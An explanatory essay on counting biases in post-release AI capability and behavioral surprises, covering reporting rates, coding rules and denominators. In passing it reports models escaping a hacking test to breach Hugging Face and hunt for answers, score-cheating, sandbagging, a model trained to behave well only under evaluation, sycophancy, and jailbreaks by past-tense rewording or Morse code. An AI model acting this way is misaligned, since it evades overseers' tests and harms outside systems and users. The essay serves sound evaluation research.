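# Reporting and selection biases in counts of AI capability surprises and behavioral surprises

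## Why a list of known cases cannot settle which surprise is more common

Before a company releases a large AI model, its staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test the model with exam questions, programming jobs, simulated hacking targets and prompts meant to provoke bad conduct. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Most large developers then publish a system card, which describes the tests, the results and the problems the company knows about. After the release, anyone can compare the model with that description, and sometimes the description turns out to be wrong.

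The tests measure two different properties: capability, which is what a model can do, and behavior (researchers also say "propensity"), which is what it tends to do. For example, the ability to write working malware is a capability, while whether a model writes malware for a stranger who asks is a matter of behavior. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a capability is a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts success across tasks, and more of it always helps. A propensity is a systematic tendency toward some kind of conduct, such as flattery or stereotyping, and a model can have too much or too little of it. A model that refuses every question about medicines is too cautious, for instance, and one that refuses none is not cautious enough.

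A capability surprise occurs when a model is found after release to be able to do materially more or less than someone stated or forecast before release. A behavioral surprise occurs when a model acts in a way, or at a rate, that nobody stated or forecast. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report of an early capability surprise. In it, Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, recalled that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript. Probably the best-known behavioral surprise is the 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so sycophantic (ready to flatter and agree) that OpenAI withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the tests before launch had generally looked good.

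Anyone who wants a longer list can search system cards, researchers' posts and incident databases, which are public collections of reported events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Even if the resulting list contained three times as many behavioral surprises as capability surprises, it would not show that developers misjudge behavior more often.

### Why people make the comparison

The comparison matters because people use it as evidence of whether a model's motives are harder to verify than its abilities. If they are, a regulator or company board should trust a test of what a model can do more than a test of how it will act.

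There is a serious case that motives are harder to measure than abilities. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values, revealed habits* suggests, as a rule of thumb, asking whether it matters that the model knows what the test is for. A model that knows a question tests honesty may well answer differently, whereas knowing that a physics problem is a test does not help solve it. An evaluator who distrusts a low score on an ability test can also train the model on that task and see whether the score rises. No similar check works for a tendency, because the training would change the tendency itself.

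*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this worry. It defines two underlying dispositions θ and θ′ as indistinguishable under a set of tests if P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every record D that the tests can yield, where P_θ(D) is the probability that a model with disposition θ produces D. Santos-Grueiro proved that if a model's behavior can depend on a signal that correlates with the test setting, good behavior in finitely many tests does not identify a single disposition. It identifies only a set of dispositions that are indistinguishable under those tests and may lead to quite different behavior elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to diverge on equivalent prompts without the signal. This shows that such models can exist, but does not show how common they are.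 The paper stresses that behavioral tests remain informative because they can still catch violations.

Carlsmith also points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that nobody can safely run the real test for the most dangerous behavior, such as an attempt to escape human control, because a model that failed it might cause serious harm.

Those who think the asymmetry is overstated reply that abilities are hard to verify too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's capability result as a lower bound, since other people may later get more out of the same model. The usual word for that effort is elicitation: the prompts, tools, training or computing time that bring out a model's full ability. It can move a score a long way. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about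 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, performance later rose from 5% to 100%. (The Meta model still had no dangerous hacking ability, so the company's conclusion survived, but its tests had not supported it.)

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same problem with computing budgets. It built a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A tester who stopped at a smaller budget would have wrongly recorded that no model could finish the attack. Extra budget used to make little difference, but AISI found that since November 2025, recent models have been able to make productive use of budgets 10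 to 50 times larger on such tasks. Forecasts of ability also go wrong. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed its earlier trend for hacking skill.

The same side can point to progress on behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues produced informative forecasts of how often OpenAI models would misbehave in use, though some forecasts missed badly. Despite the worry about untestable cases, Carlsmith thinks behavioral study of AI can be extremely powerful. Researchers can quickly and cheaply test an AI in a vast range of safe situations, varying one detail at a time, which they can't do with a human.

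Ability tests and behavioral tests are both less reliable when the result is reassuring. A high score on an ability test is fairly firm evidence of ability, but a low score may mean only that the tester did not try hard enough. Similarly, bad conduct in a behavioral test is firm evidence that the model sometimes acts badly, but good conduct may mean only that the test was too easy to recognize or did not cover the situations in which the model acts badly. The main remaining difference is that more money and training can often expose a hidden ability, while it is less clear what exposes a hidden tendency.

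### The gap between tests and use

The broadest review of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), does not conclude that either kind of surprise is more common. The report, which over 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what they do in the world. It finds current methods unreliable for assessing both capabilities and propensities, and gives three reasons.

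Many tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice exam, for instance, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and score above its ability. Models can also score below their ability, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. People can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's capability, and an accurate count of surprises has to include both errors.

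Good benchmark scores also fail to predict how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The last reason is that nobody can write a test for every use. For example, researchers have got past safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

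*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats it as common for unexpected propensities, capabilities or limitations to come to light only after deployment. Both kinds of surprise are therefore real and not just oddities. People turn to lists of known cases to judge which is more common.

### Recorded cases and true cases

A list contains only the surprises that somebody noticed, made public and entered. Call the chance that a real surprise gets that far its reporting probability. Then, on average,

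recorded cases = true cases × reporting probability

and dividing the recorded number by the reporting probability gives an estimate of the true one.

Take a list with 30 behavioral surprises and 10 capability surprises. Suppose that 60% of behavioral surprises reach the list and only 10% of capability surprises do. The true numbers are then 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 behavioral surprises and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 capability surprises. The list shows behavioral surprises ahead by three to one, when in fact capability surprises are twice as common. Other assumptions about the same list give other answers:

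| Behavioral surprises that reach the list | Capability surprises that reach the list | True behavioral surprises | True capability surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50 | about 17 |
| 60% | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 10% | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 60% | 150 | about 17 |

Only the ratio of the two percentages affects the order. If 6% of behavioral surprises and 1% of capability surprises reach the list, the true numbers are 500 and 1,000, and capability surprises are again twice as common. In general, the true ratio of behavioral to capability surprises equals the ratio on the list divided by the ratio of the reporting probabilities. The list's ratio here is 3, so the two kinds are equally common if behavioral surprises are three times as likely to reach the list, and capability surprises are more common if the reporting ratio is any higher. If the list had 12 behavioral and 10 capability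 surprises, the order would reverse at any reporting ratio above 1.2.

No reporting probability can exceed 100%, so behavioral surprises can be more than 3 times as likely to be reported as capability surprises only if fewer than a third of capability surprises reach the list. Evidence that at least a third of them do would therefore show that the list has the order right, whatever the reporting probability for behavioral surprises. The last row of the table shows that the correction can also make the behavioral lead larger than it is in the list.

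The 60% and 10% are illustrations, not findings. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If 100 capability surprises each have an independent 10% chance of reaching the list, the list will usually include between 7 and 13 of them, so dividing that count by 10% to estimate the total will usually give between 70 and 130.

### Four ways the list can mislead

Unequal reporting is one of four faults in such a list, and each needs its own repair.

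Counting each type of surprise requires classifying the cases first, and the definitions are unclear. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a model that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after release. A compiler could file this under capability, because the model handled Morse code better than its testers had allowed for, or under behavior, because it answered a request it should have refused. If compilers settle such cases by taste, the ratio on the list partly depends on who compiled it.

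The size of a case is just as hard to define. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The compiler of a list has to set a rule in advance for whether to count these as 12 cases, 100,000 cases or a single surprise about one kind of conduct (see the section on deciding what counts as a surprise).

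Even a complete list would lack a denominator, which is the number of opportunities for a surprise, such as models released, claims made, test runs or conversations. If developers had made 200 checkable statements about behavior and 1,000 about capability, the 50 behavioral and 100 capability surprises in the earlier example would mean they were wrong about behavior 25% of the time and about capability 10% of the time, which reverses the order again. Exposure, meaning how much people use a system in situations where the event could occur, also affects the count. A count can triple because a model got worse or because three times as many people were talking to it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count mixes people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use.

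There are decent reasons to expect unequal reporting of the two kinds of surprise. When a chatbot flatters or threatens a user, the user sees it and can post a screenshot. An unsuspected ability may stay hidden until someone pays for a long run with the right tools. News-based databases, as Mengesha and colleagues note, lean toward acute, dramatic events reported in English and catch fewer chronic or diffuse ones. Legal reporting duties do little to correct the imbalance. California's law on frontier models, for example, covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, which do not include underestimating a model's skill at chemistry. This suggests that capability surprises are more often missing. But a single user would also hardly notice a slight rise in how often a model misleads people, and a spectacular new ability makes headlines. We can make a reasonable guess at the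 direction of the bias, but its size is unknown. The discussion of correcting for missing and late reports covers methods for estimating it.

The reporting delay is the time from a model's release until a surprise about it enters the record. If the delay is longer for one kind of surprise, a list can look just as it would if that kind were reported less often, but the missing cases will be added later. The delay can be long for capability surprises. For example, researchers found out well after GPT-3's development that such models do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning step by step. Suppose a group of models released on the same day has 40 surprises of each kind, all of which will eventually reach the list. If every behavioral surprise surfaces within a year but only a quarter of the capability surprises do, a list made on the first anniversary shows 40 behavioral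 surprises and 10 capability surprises. A few years later, the updated list shows 40 of each. The distortion is worst for the newest models, because their surprises have had the least time to surface.

Even with all these repairs, the argument would not support a conclusion about motives. OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, although staff had discussed the risk and some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. DeepMind's first score was low because it allowed only one attempt. Both were failures of testing, and a count of such failures reflects what developers tested and how at least as much as it reflects how hard motives or abilities are to verify.

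## Deciding what counts as a surprise and sorting the cases

A case is a surprise only if it contradicts what somebody expected. So for each case, the compiler of a list needs a pre-release expectation, meaning a dated record of what the developer or an outside evaluator predicted. A usable record specifies the model, the ability or conduct, and the conditions, such as ordinary chat or a hacking test with a limit of 30 million tokens. If there are several records, the last one before release is the fairest to use, because the developer had seen the most evidence by then.

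Even famous cases can lack a record of what was expected beforehand. Amodei's story about GPT-3 and the websites includes no earlier statement that GPT-3 could not build them, and OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update without a deployment test for flattery. Under the definitions of the two surprises, any conduct counts as a behavioral surprise when no expectation was recorded, but nothing can count as a capability surprise, which inflates the behavioral count. A compiler can avoid this by filing all cases of either kind that lack a recorded expectation under a separate heading, "unaddressed".

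### Three standards for a surprise

A compiler can count a surprise when a published claim proves wrong, when a numerical forecast misses by more than a set margin, or when the result astonishes an observer. Here are seven invented cases, judged by all three standards:

| Kind | Before release | After release | Claim wrong? | Forecast missed? | Observers astonished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developer writes that the model cannot finish a hacking exercise | It finishes | Yes | No | No |
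| Capability | Developer "cannot rule out" expert chemistry skill; an evaluator forecasts a test score of 20% | It scores 45% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability | Developer writes that the model can do a small firm's accounts | It cannot | Yes | No | No |
| Behavior | Developer describes the model's flattery in the system card | Newspapers report the flattery | No | No | Yes |
| Behavior | Developer writes that the model never claims to be human | It does | Yes | No | Yes |
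| Behavior | Nobody mentions threats | It threatens a user | No | No | Yes |
| Behavior | An evaluator forecasts that it will mislead users in 1 of 10,000 conversations | It misleads them in 1 of 1,000 | No | Yes | No |

The same cases give different tallies depending on what counts as a surprise. Capability surprises outnumber behavioral ones two to one if we count wrong claims. There is one of each if we count missed forecasts, and behavioral surprises lead three to one if we count astonishment.

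Astonishment is the weakest standard because it depends so much on the observer. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that OpenAI models had entered Hugging Face's systems during a test of the models' hacking skill. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented". One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called it "absolutely wild" and explained what was surprising about it. But a commentator on the same investigation called the events "exactly what has been predicted" in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, titled its analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

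These people may all be sincere. They had different expectations, and some may have been thinking about the models' capabilities and others about their behavior. Once people know a result, they also tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. Astonishment is a good reason to look into a case, but a count based on it depends partly on who was watching.

A numerical forecast leaves less room for argument about what counts as a surprise, provided that the compiler sets the margin before looking at the results. If an evaluator forecasts a score of 20% and the model gets 28%, the result is a surprise with a margin of 5 percentage points but not with a margin of 10. Percentage points also work badly for rare behavior. In the last row of the table, the model misled users ten times as often as the evaluator forecast, but the difference is only 0.09 percentage points, so it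 would not count as a surprise under any margin suited to exam scores.

One solution is to ask forecasters for a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the result, and to count a surprise whenever the result falls outside it. Well-calibrated forecasters would then miss about 10% of the time on both capabilities and behavior, which puts the two counts on the same scale. But this standard covers only cases for which somebody made a numerical forecast.

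The date of the forecast matters too. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, includes an index of hacking skill on which Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend. Anyone who had extended that trend would have recorded a capability surprise. But Epoch AI argued that the models' ability to carry out the July attack was not surprising, because several independent tests had shown comparable skill by then. Both judgments are reasonable, because the first is based on the trend before those models and the second on tests of the models themselves.

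### Hedged claims and known behavior

A published claim is the easiest expectation to check, because anyone can compare it with the result. But the developer chooses the wording. If the developer writes that it "cannot rule out" that a model could help a novice make a weapon, that statement is true whether or not the model turns out to have that ability.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) hedges by stating that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Such caution can be sensible, but if developers hedge more about capabilities than about behavior, the count of capability surprises falls by definition, even though nobody's judgment has improved. The compiler should therefore record a hedged statement as "no checkable claim" rather than as a correct prediction.

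A developer's precautions sometimes reveal more than its wording. OpenAI required automated monitoring of the Astra-class models' written reasoning whenever they work with tools, a stricter rule than it set for weaker models. This suggests that the company took the possibility seriously, but the rule isn't a forecast, because a company may guard against something it thinks is only 5% likely to be true.

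A behavior that the developer described in the system card before release is not a surprise, however widely the press reports it later. The behavior may be harmful, and releasing the model may have been a bad decision, but the developer did not misjudge what the model would do. The exception is when the developer misjudged how common the behavior was, for example by estimating that it would occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations when it occurs in 1 in 100. A card that only calls a behavior "rare" gives someone compiling the list as little to check as one that says the developer "cannot rule out" a capability, so the two should be treated the same way. Otherwise the list would treat vague claims about behavior more harshly than vague claims about capability.

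### One fault and 500 complaints

The compiler also has to decide what to count as one surprise. Suppose a developer releases four models that share the fault of telling users they have finished jobs when they have not, and 500 users complain in total. The developer had written in two of the four system cards that the model reports honestly on its own work, and had not addressed the matter in the other two. Testers also find that three of the models can solve a programming problem that their cards had described as beyond their ability, and each discovery produces one report.

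| Unit of counting | Behavioral surprises | Capability surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Event (each complaint or report) | 500 | 3 |
| Type of behavior or ability | 1 | 1 |
| Model | 4 | 3 |
| Model-and-claim pair | 2 | 3 |

Counting events makes behavioral surprises look more than 160 times as common. Counting pairs of a model and a claim puts capability surprises ahead.

Editors of the AI Incident Database have long struggled with such repeats. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that most AI incidents are not one-off events. A chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands of them even if it rarely makes things up. Some cases have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could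 record that as one incident or one for each family.

The database handles such cases with the "variant", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines as an incident that has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same systems. The 500 complaints in the example are one incident with 499 variants if the four models count as one system, or four incidents with 496 variants in total if they count as four.

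This rule keeps a popular product from dominating a list, but it needs adapting for surprises. The database defines an incident as involving harm or near harm, and an unexpected skill at programming may harm nobody. The second condition could instead require that the cases depart from the expectation in the same way. It is also often hard to tell whether two cases have the same cause. Paeth and colleagues describe reports of accidents involving the same car models and driving systems, with no technical details to distinguish one failure from another.

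The model-and-claim pair is probably the best unit for comparing how often developers misjudge their models. Each pair is a judgment that proved right or wrong, so the count can include correct judgments as well as mistaken ones. But a developer can multiply its pairs by splitting one broad claim into ten narrow ones, so the compiler needs a rule for merging claims. Pairs that share a cause are also not independent. The two false claims about honesty in the example came from one fault, so they are weaker evidence of a general tendency to misjudge behavior than two unrelated mistakes would be. The number of complaints is still worth recording in its own column because it gives some idea of how many people the fault affected.

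### Direction and severity

A count of surprises should include cases where a developer overestimated a model's ability, as well as pleasant surprises about behavior, such as a model that rarely refuses although its developer warned of frequent refusals. People usually collect unpleasant surprises, such as a model that proves more dangerous or behaves worse than its developer expected.

Leaving out the pleasant or merely disappointing cases can change the result. Suppose a full search finds 10 underestimates of capability, 15 overestimates, 20 cases of behavior worse than expected and 2 of behavior better than expected. A list of dangerous surprises would have 20 cases for behavior and 10 for capability, while a list of all misjudgments would have 22 and 25. A compiler should publish the four numbers separately because underestimates usually matter more for safety, but the full set is needed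 to tell whether developers misjudge capability or behavior more often.

Severity needs two scores, one for how wrong the expectation was and one for how much harm followed, because either can be high while the other is low. IST placed the Hugging Face event, together with two other sets of incidents from the summer of 2026, at Level 2 on a scale of lost control that runs up to Level 5. That rating is based on what the models did and how far it reached, so it would be the same if OpenAI had predicted everything. A developer may also be badly wrong about a model's skill at geometry without anyone coming to harm. A list that includes only harmful cases will miss many capability surprises, since people often discover an ability by demonstrating it safely.

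### What did OpenAI misjudge?

The Hugging Face event is hard to classify because the models' skill and conduct and the test set-up all contributed. OpenAI reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking skill when they left their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

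There is good evidence that the skill was foreseeable. Epoch AI cites AISI's finding that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network, a task that would take human experts several working days. Earlier models had also shown substantial skill on the same test that the models were taking. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes a May 2026 paper in which Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%).

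On the other side, OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", which suggests that this had still been in some doubt. *Noam Brown*, Patel's (2026) interview with the OpenAI researcher, is headed by a line about never again wanting to be where "we underestimate the AI". That line alone doesn't establish a capability surprise, because "underestimate" could refer to what an AI can do or to how far it will go.

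The conduct was plainly unwanted. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, and traced them partly to a habit of cheating for higher scores and to persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. It is less clear whether the conduct was unexpected, because that depends on whose expectations count. Cheating of this kind has a long history in AI, as the company noted. One of its teams had also seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, so part of the conduct was already known to that team. Much of it was new to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July, because they did not understand the significance of such activity. Someone compiling a count can avoid guessing what people expected by using only written predictions, and noting separately that someone inside the company had seen warning signs.

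The set-up also failed, because OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests. It later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. It also concluded that its existing monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The rate of bad conduct evidently depended a great deal on the test conditions, which makes the models' conduct harder to judge. IST adds that seeing the exact prompts would help separate the models' own behavior from limits that people had specified badly.

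A test environment contains a model if the model cannot get out or does not try. In July the models tried and got out. OpenAI misjudged their skill or the strength of the barrier if it expected them to be unable to escape, and misjudged their conduct if it expected them not to try. The company ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards in an isolated environment, which suggests that it relied mainly on the barrier. That is a reason to take the case for a capability surprise more seriously than the public discussion of misbehaving models might suggest. However, IST reports that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up, so greater persistence may have mattered as much as greater skill.

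A strict count of surprises after release, however, would exclude the event because it happened in testing. The research prototype had no release date, so there was no pre-release expectation in the usual sense. IST instead treats this and similar incidents as having reached deployment because they affected real systems. That makes sense for judging danger, but for judging how well developers predict their released products, "after release" has to mean after the model's release, not after its contact with the outside world. The event fits best on a separate list of surprises in testing, along with the incidents that Anthropic found when it audited its own test runs.

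### A rule for mixed cases

Forcing every case into one of two boxes would hide these difficulties. A better rule asks about capability and behavior separately:

1. Copy out the last relevant expectation before release, with its date. If there is none, file the case as unaddressed.
2. Check that the event happened after release. If it happened earlier, move it to the list of surprises in testing and judge it by what people expected before the test.
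3. Decide whether the model showed materially more or less ability than the record allowed for.
4. Decide whether the model's conduct, or the rate of it, departed from the record.

A case counts as "both" if the answer to each of the last two questions is yes, and as "neither" if both answers are no. The "neither" label covers known behavior that later made headlines and accidents that came only from the set-up, such as an employee giving a model the wrong password.

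Two imagined readers can help answer the last two questions. The first already knew exactly what the model could do. If the case would still contradict that reader's expectations, it involves conduct. The second already knew exactly how the model tends to act. If the case would still contradict that reader's expectations, it involves ability. For example, the case of the model that gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code is a behavioral surprise if its developer had claimed that it refused such requests. It is also a capability surprise only if someone had stated or forecast that the model could not handle Morse code that well.

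Coders should also record how sure they are. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme in which coders mark each entry "known" or "potential", give their reasons, and include a passage from the original report. Later editors can upgrade or downgrade an entry as evidence arrives. On the testing list, the Hugging Face event would probably go under "both", with capability and behavior each marked "potential" and a separate note that failures in the set-up are "known".

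Two people should code every case independently, ideally without knowing which result the compiler hopes for. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduce disagreement between coders but do not remove it, partly because people bring different experiences to the work. Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders, since they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

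κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the coders sort 50 cases into capability only, behavior only, both and neither. One uses the four labels 12, 18, 11 and 9 times, the other 13, 16, 12 and 9 times, and they agree on 37 cases, or 74%. To find the chance agreement, multiply the two coders' shares for each label and add up the results:

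(12×13 + 18×16 + 11×12 + 9×9) ÷ 50² ≈ 0.26

Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 0.65. This is decent agreement, but the coders disagree on 13 of the 50 cases, and a third person has to settle them. The compiler should publish the kappa from before any discussion of these cases, because coders who have talked a case over are no longer independent. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders apply the rule in the same way, and the rule itself could be bad.

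Say that the final result is 12 cases of capability only, 17 of behavior only, 12 of both and 9 of neither. The comparison now depends on what the compiler does with the 12 mixed cases:

| Treatment of the mixed cases | Behavioral surprises | Capability surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 17 | 12 |
| Count each under both headings | 29 | 24 |
| Count all as behavior | 29 | 12 |
| Count all as capability | 17 | 24 |

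Behavior leads by 5 to 17 cases in three of the rows and trails by 7 in the other. Counting each mixed case under both headings is the most natural choice, because both expectations failed. This keeps the lead at 5 cases but makes it proportionally smaller, at 29 to 24 instead of 17 to 12.

If one kind of surprise leads among the unmixed cases by more than the number of mixed cases, it stays ahead however the compiler assigns the mixed cases. Here the lead is 5 and there are 12 mixed cases, so which kind leads depends on the coding rule.

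## Choosing the denominator

After sorting the cases, a compiler divides them by the number of opportunities for a surprise. The compiler can count opportunities in several ways, which can give very different rates for the same events. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, describes a November contest in which 4,508 people sent AI models 5.7 million messages designed to get past their safeguards. Of those messages, 157,308 worked, a success rate of 2.8% per message. But 26% of the participants succeeded at least once, and the safeguards of all 24 ranked models failed at least once, so the rate per model was 100%.

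For surprises, there are five obvious candidates:

| Denominator | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | What share of models surprised people? | A model with 300 claims counts the same as one with 3 |
| Claims made before release | How often was the developer wrong? | Some claims get far more testing than others |
| Test runs | How often does it happen in tests? | The tester chooses the situations |
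| Conversations | How often does it happen in use? | Developers rarely publish the number |
| Users | What share of people met with it? | One person may use the model 100 times as much as another |

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that the choice is easy for self-driving cars because regulators can see both the crashes and the miles driven. It is much harder for AI in hospitals. One could divide the harm by the number of patient visits during which the software is running, clinical decisions it informs, or outputs it generates. If 10 patients are harmed in 1,000 visits, which involve 5,000 such decisions and 200,000 outputs, the rate is 1% by visits, 0.2% by decisions, or 0.005% by outputs. Santoro adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible.

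A count of the organizations that use a system can't replace a count of its uses. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

### Conduct per use, ability per serious attempt

The natural denominator for behavioral surprises is the amount of use, such as the number of conversations. A model that misleads people in 1 of every 1,000 conversations will do so about 1,000 times in a million conversations, and each time is a new event.

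The natural denominator for ability, by contrast, is the number of tasks that somebody tried with serious effort, which means suitable tools, a large computing budget and several attempts. Once a model has solved a problem that its developer thought was beyond it, solving it again adds little evidence. Ordinary use may also never give the model a chance to show the ability. No model that AISI tested could finish AISI's simulated network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so everyday chats would not have revealed that skill, however many there were.

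The task is a better unit here than the single attempt. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten can solve it with repeated attempts, but a score of 10% would obscure this. People seldom publish the tasks on which serious effort failed, but the denominator needs to include them, because otherwise even a weak model would have a success rate of 100%.

Suppose that in its first year a model has 500 million conversations and misleads users in 50,000 of them. Testers also make a serious effort to get it to complete 20 tasks that the developer had described as beyond it, and it completes 4. The behavioral rate is 0.01% and the capability rate is 20%. Both rates are valid, but they don't show that capability surprises were 2,000 times as common, because one is per conversation and the other is per task. Dividing the 4 tasks by 500 million conversations would be worse, because the capability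 rate would then fall whenever people used the model more for unrelated things.

### A common unit

A fair comparison of capability and behavioral surprises needs the same unit in both denominators. Either the released model or the pre-release claim works, since a model can have either kind of surprise and a claim can be about capabilities or behavior.

Counting models is simple, but the result depends on how much the developer wrote. If a model comes with n claims and each has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one surprise is

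1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a developer makes 10 claims about behavior and 50 about capability for each model, and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. Then 40% of its models will have at least one behavioral surprise and 92% will have at least one capability surprise, although the developer judges both equally well. Dividing the number of surprises by the number of claims gives the correct rate, 5% for each.

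Using claims as the denominator has its own problem, because some claims are tested by much more use than others. Suppose a developer writes that its model never claims to be human, but the model does so in one of every million conversations. If users report every instance, the chance that the claim fails in public is about 1% after 10,000 conversations and 95% after 3 million. The developer's mistake is the same in both cases, but it is more likely to be exposed if the product is popular. A claim that states a rate, such as "fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations", largely avoids this problem, because more use mainly makes the measured rate more precise.

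The compiler should therefore separate the claims that somebody has tested from those that nobody has. The rule for what counts as tested has to come first. It might be a million monitored conversations for a claim about behavior, or serious effort by two independent teams for a claim about ability, in each case within a year of release. Here is an invented tally:

| | Behavior | Capability |
|---|---|---|
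| Claims made | 400 | 2,000 |
| Claims tested | 300 | 200 |
| Claims found wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong, as a share of all claims | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of tested claims | 10% | 15% |

Developers seem five times worse at judging behavior than capability if we divide surprises by all claims, but worse at judging capability if we divide by tested claims. The second comparison is fairer, but people tend to test the claims they already doubt, so the untested capability claims may be wrong less than 15% of the time. The best remedy would be to test a random sample of each kind of claim.

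### Separating harm from exposure

Checking a claim about how often a model misbehaves in use requires knowing how often the conduct occurred and how often it could have occurred. Developers rarely publish either number. Mengesha and colleagues have a method for estimating both from public sources. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using an authoritative count if there is one, combining partial sources if there isn't, and asking experts for a range only if that fails too. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

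Their main example is conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The harm is a bad response, meaning one that encourages the person or fails to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure by taking the roughly 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users in the US and scaling up to cover other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that around 0.15% of these users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the share OpenAI had reported for its own users in a given week. To estimate harm, they multiplied these conversations by the share of bad responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's tests of its successive models to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

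| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The total rose by about two thirds while the rate fell by 44%. The last factor is (4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4), or about 0.56. Mengesha and colleagues print the division upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55 (3/1.7 is about 1.8), but this doesn't affect their conclusion. Meanwhile, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, so anyone relying on the database would have seen a sixfold increase.

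The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% share was the same in every week of both years and for every chatbot.
- Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent are a good stand-in for seeking support about suicide or self-harm.
- Each such user had one relevant conversation a week. In reality some had several, and a conversation that lasted three weeks counts three times.
- Other companies' chatbots responded badly as often as ChatGPT did.
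- ChatGPT users kept to the default model, and the bad-response rate before GPT-4o, for which there are no data, was also 60%.
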